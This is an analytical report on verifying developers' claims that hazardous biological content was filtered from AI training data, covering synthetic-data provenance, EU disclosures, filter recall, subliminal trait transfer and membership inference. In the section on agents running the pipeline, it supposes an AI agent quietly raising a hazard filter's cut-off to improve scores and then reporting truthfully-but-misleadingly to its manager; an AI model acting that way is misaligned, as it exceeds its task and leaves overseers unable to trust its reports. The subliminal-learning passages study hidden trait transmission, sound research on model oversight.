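K2-Horizon's team did not check most of its synthetic text, but a signatory could still know which model wrote it, what instructions the model received and which source documents it used. The signatory could also search the output like any other text.

Filtering web data for hazardous content gives less assurance when a model later writes some of the training data. Suppose a developer removes papers on virus engineering from its web data and then uses an older model to write a million textbook passages on microbiology. If the older model was trained on those papers, it can reproduce their methods in the passages, which enter the training corpus unfiltered unless the developer runs the filter again.

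A developer could partly undo its own filter by trying to fill gaps in its training data. OpenAI says that it uses specialised models to add data in domains where specialised training data is "comparatively scarce". Virology becomes scarce once a filter has removed much of it. An automated routine that identified scarce subjects and requested more text on them could then replace some of the removed material, unless it was set to exclude those subjects. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, but ruling it out would require the list of subjects and the prompts.

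Rewriting makes documents harder to trace. When a model paraphrases a paper, the title, authors' names and original sentences can disappear, so a search for the paper may find nothing. To trace the paper, the signatory would need a link from each rewritten passage to its source.

The European Commission's template for public summaries counts AI feedback during reinforcement learning as synthetic data but exempts models that only "clean or enrich data". A model that turns a badly formatted web page into clear prose arguably both cleans the page and writes a new one, and the template gives no test for when cleaning becomes writing. A provider could therefore classify a very large rewriting project as cleaning and leave it out of the summary.

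The synthetic-data field also covers only text that the provider produced or had someone produce for it. If a member of the public writes a web page with a chatbot and the provider's crawler collects it, the page counts as ordinary crawled data. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, so it must contain many such pages, and neither OpenAI nor its readers could identify which models wrote them.

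### Agents that run the pipeline

An AI agent can choose datasets, write and run the filtering code, and revise it if the results are poor. K2-Horizon's largest model searched the web during training, and its queries determined part of what it read. This is a small documented example of lost human control.

An agent asked to improve a model's score on medical exams might notice that the hazard filter has removed useful microbiology, raise the filter's cut-off so that fewer documents fail, and see the score improve. It could then truthfully report that it applied the hazard filter to all documents, and a manager who signed the report would not learn that the cut-off had changed. To find the change, the manager would need the agent's commands and each version of the code, preferably from a log that the agent had no permission to edit.

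It is hard to tell how much of this work agents already do at the large companies. In its safety documentation for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI judges that neither new model reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgment is about the models' capabilities and does not show who ran the data pipeline, since an agent far below the threshold could still change a cut-off.

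| What the AI does | What a signatory can know | Records that would have to survive | What an EU provider must disclose publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges documents | The rule, the totals and samples checked by hand | The classifier's exact version and training examples, the cut-offs, and a score for every document kept or dropped | At most a general approach to selection |
| Writes or rewrites documents | The generating model, its instructions and its source material | The exact model version, prompts and settings, and a link from each output to its source | The names of generating models on the market, and some information about others |
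| Runs the pipeline | The agent's instructions and its final report | Every command, code change and download, in a log the agent cannot edit | Nothing specific |

### Traits that pass through harmless text

Even a signatory who searched every synthetic document could still miss something, because a text can teach a model things that a reader cannot see in it. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

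Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, so a hazard filter would find only numbers in the remaining lists. Then they train a "student" model on those lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on a million such lists, and built on the same Qwen model as its teacher, named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers.

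In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same pretrained base model. Later results mostly support this, though they show some transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction, for three animals. In the million-list run, however, a student from the Llama family went from naming the cat in none of 1,000 answers to naming it in a few percent. The same paper notes that other researchers have passed traits between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers.

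Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition more systematically with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students came to favour the target animal more than every student in the control group did. The median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, only 14 percent of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A shared base model therefore makes a very large difference, though it isn't necessary.

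Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. In their tests, the effect disappeared under full training. It also depended on the system prompt, the background instructions given to the model. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Tang and colleagues did find transfer under full training, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect is real, but a developer could easily train on another model's output without ever observing it.

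Until recently the evidence covered only simple preferences and behaviours. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues extended it to skills in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent accuracy, and to 59.8 percent in a variant that trained only part of each network. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve, and neither did a student from a different model family.

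Another experiment tested whether the student could learn a skill it lacked entirely, predicting the output of a small, randomly generated network that turns four numbers into four others. When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, it learned part of the skill. Its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's. Training on the words alone taught it the answer format but nothing measurable about the network.

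None of these experiments involved weapons knowledge. A working protocol for making a pathogen contains many specific facts, and the result for words alone suggests that a student model would have difficulty learning them from text that never mentions them. The letter-counting result is a little more worrying, because the student already had some of the skill and unrelated text strengthened it. Unrelated text might also strengthen virology knowledge that a model had learned from documents a filter missed, but nobody appears to have tested this. For now, it is more plausible that a student would learn a dangerous method from a synthetic textbook in which another model openly described it.

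The experiments show that a search of the text can miss something that changes the model. In one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the student wrote the training text itself and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next word, yet the teacher's preference still passed to the student. An archive of the text would have contained none of the teacher's contribution. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities, most of the transfer disappeared, so an auditor who had those numbers could have spotted much of the problem.

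Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with equally strong preferences could differ greatly in how much they passed those preferences on, depending on how their training documents were written. They conclude that anyone who wants to know what a teacher transmits has to examine that teacher's own training data.

### Tracing GPT-6 Astra's teachers

Readers should be able to partly trace the origins of model-generated training data by following the names of the generating models from one EU summary to the next. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 but does not link to their summaries. It introduces the list with "including", so there may be other models on the market that it does not name. OpenAI also mentions specialised internal and third-party models, without naming them or describing their training data.

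GPT-5.6 is the hardest model to trace. It comes in versions called Luna, Sol and Terra, and OpenAI does not say which of them wrote data for Astra. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary only for Luna, according to its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). The lab gave the summary's section on synthetic and other data 92.73 percent for transparency, although the summary form requires very little information about what the models wrote.

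OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) leads one step further back, to GPT-5.4, the only generating model it names, again after "including". The AI Accountability Lab lists a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it doesn't list GPT-5.4 itself among either the summaries it found or those it considers missing. A summary for GPT-5.4 may still exist.

The summary for an older model shows what probably lies behind these. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) names GPT-5, the "o-series" of reasoning models and the GPT-4 family. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.2 wrote anything for GPT-5.4, so these older models may have no connection to Astra. If they do, the published summaries don't trace it much further. GPT-5 came out five days after the duty to publish summaries began, with only the brief passage on training data that Open Future criticised. The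 o-series and the GPT-4 family were on the market before the duty began, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to describe their training data.

In its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI uses an identical paragraph to say that internal and third-party models "may be used" to generate examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes. These models could matter most for hazardous content, since a specialised scientific model would be a natural choice for writing specialised scientific text. But a reader cannot tell from the summaries whether OpenAI has such a model, or whether anyone filtered that model's training data.

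It is also difficult to tell whether the documents have changed. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) lists 26 June 2026 as the last update to the GPT-5.5 summary. The later copy is dated 29 July and is still labelled version 1. If AIAL copied the date correctly, OpenAI revised the summary without changing its version number, although the template asks providers to link to previous versions.

OpenAI states that neither Astra nor GPT-5.5 is a modification of an earlier model. If each started from its own base model, subliminal transfer of hidden traits between them should be weak. Transfer from the unnamed internal models could be stronger, because some of them could be early versions of Astra. A separate base model also would not prevent GPT-5.4 from writing a dangerous method in plain English.

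### A disclosure that a model may have written

A model may also have written one of the disclosures. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic used AI to write its whole filing under California's AB 2013. He gives three pieces of evidence. The layout and phrasing match habits he associates with Anthropic's model Claude, such as dark blue headings, pale grey italics and bulleted lists with bold labels. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, classified the filing as 100 percent AI-generated. The title stored in the PDF still begins with "[DRAFT]".

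Johnston misreads Pangram's claim that it mislabels only one human document in 10,000 when he puts the chance that AI wrote the entire filing at about 99.99 percent. A false-positive rate is the chance that the detector flags a text a person wrote. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on how common AI-written texts are. If models wrote only ten of every 10,000 company filings, a detector that caught all ten would also flag about one human filing, so a flagged filing would have about a 91 percent chance of being AI-written. Johnston's figure would be right if models wrote about half of all filings. Given the matching style, his conclusion is still probably correct, at least for most of the text.

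The leftover word "draft" is stronger evidence of poor checking than of who wrote the text. Johnston's article includes no response from Anthropic, which may have an explanation. For example, lawyers may have supplied the facts and used Claude to set them out.

Using a model to draft a filing is not a fault in itself, since a lawyer could check each sentence against the company's records before signing it. Johnston's better evidence is that some answers read as though nobody had checked them. Anthropic described its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained a model on 15 trillion in 2024. It referred readers to its system cards for the dates of data collection, but Johnston could not find the dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest model. Anthropic also wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such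 information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

Johnston then asked Claude to write a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary AI company, giving it only the text of the law and telling it to assume standard industry practice. Some of the results contained phrases nearly identical to those in Anthropic's filing, so a model with no access to a company's data could have produced much of that filing. This would be a serious problem for an exclusion claim, because a model can write "we removed hazardous biological content" whether or not anybody removed it.

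Johnston acknowledges that Anthropic's filing was longer, and in many ways more detailed, than the OpenAI and xAI filings, which he thinks people wrote. He also criticises the law for not requiring developers to report on biological-weapons information in their training data or the steps they took to filter it.

### What automated pipelines could record

Automation could also leave signatories better informed than manual sorting did. People who sort documents by hand seldom write down why they kept each one, and they may have left the company by the time a regulator asks. Software can record every decision, and a developer can rerun the same classifier on the same page. LAION's case supports this argument, since Thiel's search depended on the safety scores that LAION's classifier had recorded.

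Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping records of how synthetic data was made. If K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens came in passages of 1,000 tokens, there would be 10 billion passages. A 100-token record for each, giving the model version, prompt and source, would total a trillion tokens, or about 4 terabytes of text, which fits on a single hard drive. Keeping the source documents and the teacher model's probabilities would take far more space, but a developer could keep them for a random sample.

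Records are harder to preserve when a developer generates text with another company's model, because the developer may have only the model's name and can't rerun the model after that company withdraws it. An agent's explanation of why it changed a filter is weaker evidence than the code it ran, since the explanation is itself model-written text. If the log has 10 billion records, the signatory would need software to read it, perhaps another language model.

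A signatory could deal with much of this by testing the log before relying on it. They could pick a few thousand documents at random, including some that the filter had dropped, and have a person trace each one from its source to the point where it was kept or dropped. If the traces matched the log, the signatory could truthfully state which version of the filter had scored every document and at what cut-off, even if people had read very little of the corpus. They would still not know how many hazardous documents had scored below the cut-off and stayed in.

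## How automated filters remove hazardous text and how much they leave

The third premise of an exclusion claim is that the filter removed nearly all the hazardous documents. Even a complete log of the filter's decisions does not establish this. The premise depends on how many hazardous documents remain and whether that small number could teach a model anything dangerous.

### How a staged filter works

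It would cost too much to examine every document closely, so developers run the cheapest test first and save the expensive ones for documents that look suspicious. A filter with all the common stages would handle the lawful paper on how a virus adapts to a new host like this:

1. Software searches each document for the terms on a word list, such as the names of pathogens and laboratory techniques. A gardening page has none of them and stays in the corpus without further checks. The virology paper has dozens and goes on to the next stage.
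2. A classifier, trained on documents already labelled hazardous or harmless, gives the paper a score between 0 and 1. This stage can clear a leaflet about hand-washing that happens to mention pathogens.
3. A large language model compares the paper with a written definition of the hazard and gives its own verdict.
4. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

Many developers skip the third stage because of its cost. Chen and colleagues tested six ways of detecting weapons-related text, and the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a definition. It was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller model they had trained for the task.

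The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier. O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds with the same word list and classifier. The filter removed 2.02 percent of their midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96 percent at 0.0105. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but discards more harmless text.

Errors also accumulate when a document has to fail every stage before the developer removes it. Suppose the word list catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, the classifier catches 95 percent of those, and the language model confirms 97 percent of the documents that both flagged. Together, the three stages catch only about 90 percent. A developer can avoid this by removing any document that fails any stage, but will then lose more harmless text.

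### Recall, false positives and residue

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches. The ones it misses stay in the corpus as residue. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless documents that it removes.

If 1 in 100,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion is hazardous, the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 95 percent recall removes 95,000 of them and leaves 5,000. If its false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also discards about 50 million harmless documents, so only about one in 530 of the documents it removes is hazardous.

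The residue changes a great deal with recall, while the total amount removed hardly changes at all:

| Recall | Hazardous documents left | Share of the corpus removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.50% |
| 80% | 20,000 | 0.50% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 0.50% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.50% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.50% |

The table uses the same false-positive rate for every filter, although a developer who lowers the threshold to improve recall will usually remove more harmless text too. The first and last filters differ by a factor of 500 in how much hazardous text they leave. A developer using either one could truthfully write "we filtered the data for hazardous content" and add that this removed half a percent of the data.

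Filtering for "harmful content" does not always cover weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among its safety measures, but the details cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms for future training data.

### Where the labels come from

To measure recall, a developer needs documents whose correct labels are known. Hazardous documents are too rare to collect by reading at random. In the example above, someone would have to read about 10 million documents to find 100 hazardous ones. Developers therefore get their labels in other ways, each of which can make a filter look better than it is.

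One way is to start with papers that experts have chosen. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology papers assembled for WMDP, the public test of weapons-related proxy knowledge from which they also drew their word list. For contrast, they used general biology papers from the same project, which had excluded any containing keywords from the sensitive topics. This removed many of the borderline papers on which experts would disagree, so a filter will do better than it would with them included.

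Nearly all these papers were also written like journal articles, while the same knowledge might appear on the web as a lecture or an exam question. O'Brien and colleagues tried to correct for this by having a language model rewrite papers in other styles. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages, and told it to mark borderline text as hazardous. Those labels come from a single model, and nobody knows how often virologists would agree with them.

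Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a model to write them. The hazardous examples were its answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. When the researchers added their most accurate judge as a second filtering stage, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this is because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test.

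Published scores often combine recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, in a single number called F1. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 for the classifier they chose. Depending on its precision, its recall on the synthetic test could have been anywhere from about 89 to 100 percent. Even if the classifier did equally well on real text, it could miss up to roughly 11,000 of every 100,000 hazardous documents.

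### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The fullest public test of a hazard filter is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data to measure how the filter affected the finished models.

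The researchers built the word list by using Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers and then to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept terms that appeared mainly or fairly often in the sensitive papers, which left 6,178. A document with two or more of these terms failed the first stage. The stronger version of the filter removed every document that failed, about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents.

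The weaker version used the same word list for pretraining, but in midtraining a classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Even the most thorough combination the team tried took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, so the added computation is a weak reason not to filter.

On the test set of papers and their rewritten versions, the word list had a recall of 98.02 percent, but it also flagged about half of the harmless documents. Recall rose to 98.21 percent when the researchers added the labelled web pages, but they had taken those pages from documents that the word list had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about hazardous web pages that contain fewer than two of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the filter's accuracy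 on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

The researchers read a few of the removed documents. Many were virology and public health papers, which the filter was meant to remove. Others were plainly harmless. For example, the classifier rejected an article on oil prices during the pandemic, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had interrupted.

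Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Before testing the models, the researchers had to fix the WMDP biology questions, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

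| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Stronger filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weaker filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lost 40 to 50 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The difference between the two filters is small enough to be noise. General ability barely declined, and the weaker filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test.

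The filtered models still beat chance on multiple-choice questions, and the reason is unclear. They may have learned something from the hazardous text the filters missed, or they may have found more tricks for guessing. The researchers lean towards tricks, and another of their experiments gives some support to this. They trained models on false statements about dangerous biology and expected scores to fall further, but scores often rose. They suspect the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

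The filter's advantage was greatest when the researchers attacked the models by training them further on the WMDP papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the other protections but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

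O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Other attacks might also work better than theirs.

The researchers list several more limits. Their models were small by current standards, handled only text, and did not go through the formal fine-tuning that usually teaches a model to follow instructions. The tests used multiple-choice questions about proxy facts, and practical work on a weapon requires much more than answering them. The researchers also took the benchmark's definition of the hazard as given. Filtering gave no protection when they put paper abstracts containing the answers in the prompt, since filtered and unfiltered models both did well.

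O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of harm. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model easier to provoke into toxic replies. O'Brien's team suggests that filters work best against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and less well against general habits such as rudeness. If so, weapons-related science is among the more promising targets for filtering.

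### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33 percent reduction because it removed a third of the model's accuracy above random guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

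The filter had a real but modest effect, leaving two thirds of that small lead. Chen and colleagues do not report how many documents they removed. They reviewed samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they meant to remove, but that check does not show what the filter missed. They also left open whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

Less information is available about filtering for models that people actually use. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

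This disclosure is much better than OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra, because it names a subject and identifies the filter. But the filter's recall is unknown. Halving a dataset is also a weak way to exclude anything, because each dangerous document had a 50% chance of staying in if OpenAI chose the documents at random.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained versions of the larger model as an attacker might, to see whether it could be made highly capable in biology, chemistry or cyber attacks. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other open models, and on most of the tests at least one of those models already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. These results help to judge the risk of releasing the model, but to judge the filter, one would also need the scores of a gpt-oss model trained without it.

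O'Brien and colleagues surveyed six sets of developers' documents, including OpenAI's. None gives precise details of how much text the developer removed or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could easily do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it".

### Filtering words instead of documents

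A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology.

The filter scored every token for whether it carried medical knowledge. It might leave a sentence about a hospital's new car park untouched, but it would mark the whole phrase in a sentence about inserting a catheter. Training then either kept the marked tokens in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

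Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each one on medical text. To match the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation if whole documents had been filtered out, and less than 1/7,000 if tokens had been replaced with blanks. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

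The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the same factors held at that size, document filtering would leave a model about as knowledgeable in the filtered subject as an unfiltered one trained with 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly ten times what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. With token filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would need only about a twentieth of what they used. These are rough estimates, because nobody has tested whether the factors hold at that size, and they grew with model size in these experiments.

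Rathi and Radford's token classifier was a better filter than their document classifier, even though it had a lower F1 score (0.894 versus 0.941). The scores measure different tasks, so a disclosure that reports a score also needs to describe the task. A document classifier can label nearly every document correctly and still leave medical sentences in the ones it keeps.

When Rathi and Radford reversed some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives, and larger models recovered much of the useful knowledge from the text that remained. But random errors probably do less harm than real ones. A classifier trained only on English might miss every hazardous document in another language, leaving a complete account of a method rather than the scattered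 pieces that random errors would leave.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the effect of mislabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, which steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a designated part of the network that developers can later remove. In an artificial test with two languages, very little information from texts the labels had missed leaked into the rest of the network. The method also kept more useful knowledge than filtering did when the researchers tried to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, though it makes training less efficient.

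Anthropic describes a related method, GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. Its researchers tested GRAM in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the data, and the resulting model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model did.

These methods would complicate an exclusion claim. A developer that used one would deliberately train on the hazardous text and then delete what the model had learned from it. The developer could not truthfully claim to have kept the text out of the corpus, but its model might be safer than one from a developer that had filtered badly and could make that claim.

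### How much residue is enough to teach a model

Nobody knows how many hazardous documents a model needs to learn a dangerous method, and there is probably no single number. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how models' recall of a fact varies with how often it appeared in about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The paper does not define a point at which a model has learned something, partly because a model can often work out or guess an answer from related facts.

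There is some evidence that models learn almost nothing from facts that are very rare in their training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies models trained on a small amount of fact-rich text mixed into a large amount of web text. The models learned few of the facts when the fact-rich text's share of the mix was below a threshold, above which their accuracy improved quickly. The 5,000 documents remaining in the example corpus are about one in 2 million, which could well be below the threshold.

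But the threshold is lower for larger models, which can learn facts from a smaller share of fact-rich text. A much larger model might therefore learn something from the text a filter leaves behind, even if a 7-billion-parameter model learned nothing from it.

This finding is compatible with Rathi and Radford's result that their filters became more effective as models grew. They measured effectiveness by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filters miss.

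*Deep Ignorance* offers some indirect reassurance about the text that filters miss. Its filters must have missed some hazardous text, but not enough to lift the models above chance when the answer options were hidden. The researchers then attacked those models by training them on the 24,453 sensitive papers twice, and the models still resisted. A few thousand stray documents would presumably have taught them less. However, even the unfiltered model had learned the subject poorly, scoring only 36 percent on that test. An average over a thousand questions could also mask one procedure that a model had learned well.

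How much the remaining documents overlap may matter more than how many there are. If 5,000 documents remain, a model trains on each method once if they all cover different subjects, but trains on the same protocol 5,000 times if they are all copies or paraphrases of it. A developer that repeats its best pages seven times, as Olmo 3's developers did, could raise that count to 35,000.

Filters can also miss a few hazardous sentences within a document. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English training documents, some of which quoted a little French. A filter that judges whole documents would have had little reason to remove an English article for one French quotation, and it could likewise miss a hazardous passage in a long, otherwise harmless report.

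### The figures a disclosure would need

Developers and researchers have published very different amounts of evidence about their filters:

| Source | What the filter targeted | Test score | Share removed | Measured effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Proxy knowledge for biological threats | Recall of 98%, mainly on scientific papers | 8.42% of pretraining documents with the word list | 36.3% to 24.4% with options hidden |
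| Chen and colleagues | Information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic text | Not reported | 33.7% to 30.8% on weapons questions |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, as a stand-in | F1 of 0.894 for tokens | 3% to 50% of tokens in one experiment | Over 7,000 times less effective computation |
| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | None | Several biology datasets cut by about half | None for the filter alone |
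| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Sexual content and personal data | None | None | None |

For an exclusion claim to be credible, a developer would have to publish at least its definition of the hazard, the filter's measured recall with a description of the test set, and the share of the corpus the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues published far more, including their code and trained models, but withheld the removed documents and some sensitive parts of their prompts.

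A developer should define the hazardous text it filters precisely enough for two specialists to sort the same papers in roughly the same way. "Hazardous biosecurity knowledge" is too loose. The developer could, for example, name the Biosecurity Data Levels it removed. It should also say which stages of training the filter covered, because filtering the pretraining corpus helps little if the developer adds unfiltered scientific text in midtraining.

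A recall figure means little unless readers know how many hazardous documents the test contained, who labelled them, and whether they came in the forms and languages found in the corpus. Some of the documents should come from text that the filter passed, since otherwise the test may include only documents that the filter catches. "95 percent on 2,000 documents that virologists selected from unfiltered web pages in six languages" would be a more useful statement than "95 percent" alone.

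The share removed is the easiest of the three to report and to misread. A large share may mean only that the filter removed a lot of harmless text, as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* did. A small share can be more informative because it limits how much hazardous text the filter could have caught. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous and a developer has removed only one in a million, its filter caught at most a tenth of the hazardous documents.

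## Whether an outsider can verify what was left out

The fourth premise of an exclusion claim is that someone outside the company can check it. A developer could publish a precise definition of the hazard, its filter's recall and the share of documents it removed, but readers would still have to trust the developer on all three.

A claim that hazardous content was left out of a training corpus is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One hazardous document disproves it, which is why Thiel could fault LAION-5B after searching only a small part of it. To confirm the claim, an outsider would have to account for the whole corpus. They would also need evidence that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else, because the developer could hand over a clean corpus and train on a different one.

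### Testing the model alone

Most outsiders can only query the finished model. They can try to work out from its behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data, which is called membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained one model to recognise how another's predictions differed between data it had trained on and data it had not. With language models, researchers usually look at the probability the model gives to each successive token of a document. A model that has trained on the paper about how a virus adapts to a new host should give that paper's tokens slightly higher probabilities than it otherwise would.

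Some documents, such as contracts in standard legal wording, are predictable even to a model that never trained on them. The strongest methods for testing whether a document was in the training data therefore use reference models, trained without the document, to estimate how predictable it would be anyway. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried this on models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The method worked, but in practical settings its AUC was below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5.

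Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually well-controlled test on OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated its 50-billion-token midtraining stage in the original data order, but replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with new documents. They chose these documents at random, one from each pair matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's own run, which used the same data except for the replacements, served as the comparison.

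With the twin as a reference, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767 for new documents inserted once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the held-out documents, it detected 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. No real outsider has such a twin, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well, at 0.745. An outsider would need the developer's data to train that model. Without any reference model, the best method scored 0.566.

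A negative result would support an exclusion claim, but only very weakly here, because the attack missed over 96 percent of the inserted documents. An auditor who saw a 50 percent chance that a model had trained on the virology paper should lower that estimate only to about 49 percent after a negative result.

Repetition makes documents easier to detect. The attack detected 79 percent of the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, though they tested only about 100 pairs at that level. Collections are also easier to detect than single documents. With the twin as the reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. A biosecurity group could test a list of dangerous papers this way if it had a close reference model and similar papers it knew the developer had left out.

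Without those similar papers, the result could mislead. Inserting arXiv papers into the training data also made the model more familiar with arXiv papers it had never seen. This general gain was nearly twice the extra gain for a particular paper from training on it. A model trained on plenty of harmless virology might therefore look as though it had trained on the dangerous papers. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar problem in earlier attacks, which often flagged items that resembled the training data but weren't in it.

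Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even a positive result from these attacks is not sound proof that a commercial model trained on a document. The accuser has to show that the attack would rarely flag the document if the model had not trained on it. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the document, and an outsider cannot retrain it to find out. Some researchers instead measure false alarms on text written after the model's training ended. But newer text mentions newer dates and events, so an attack could distinguish it from older text without detecting training.

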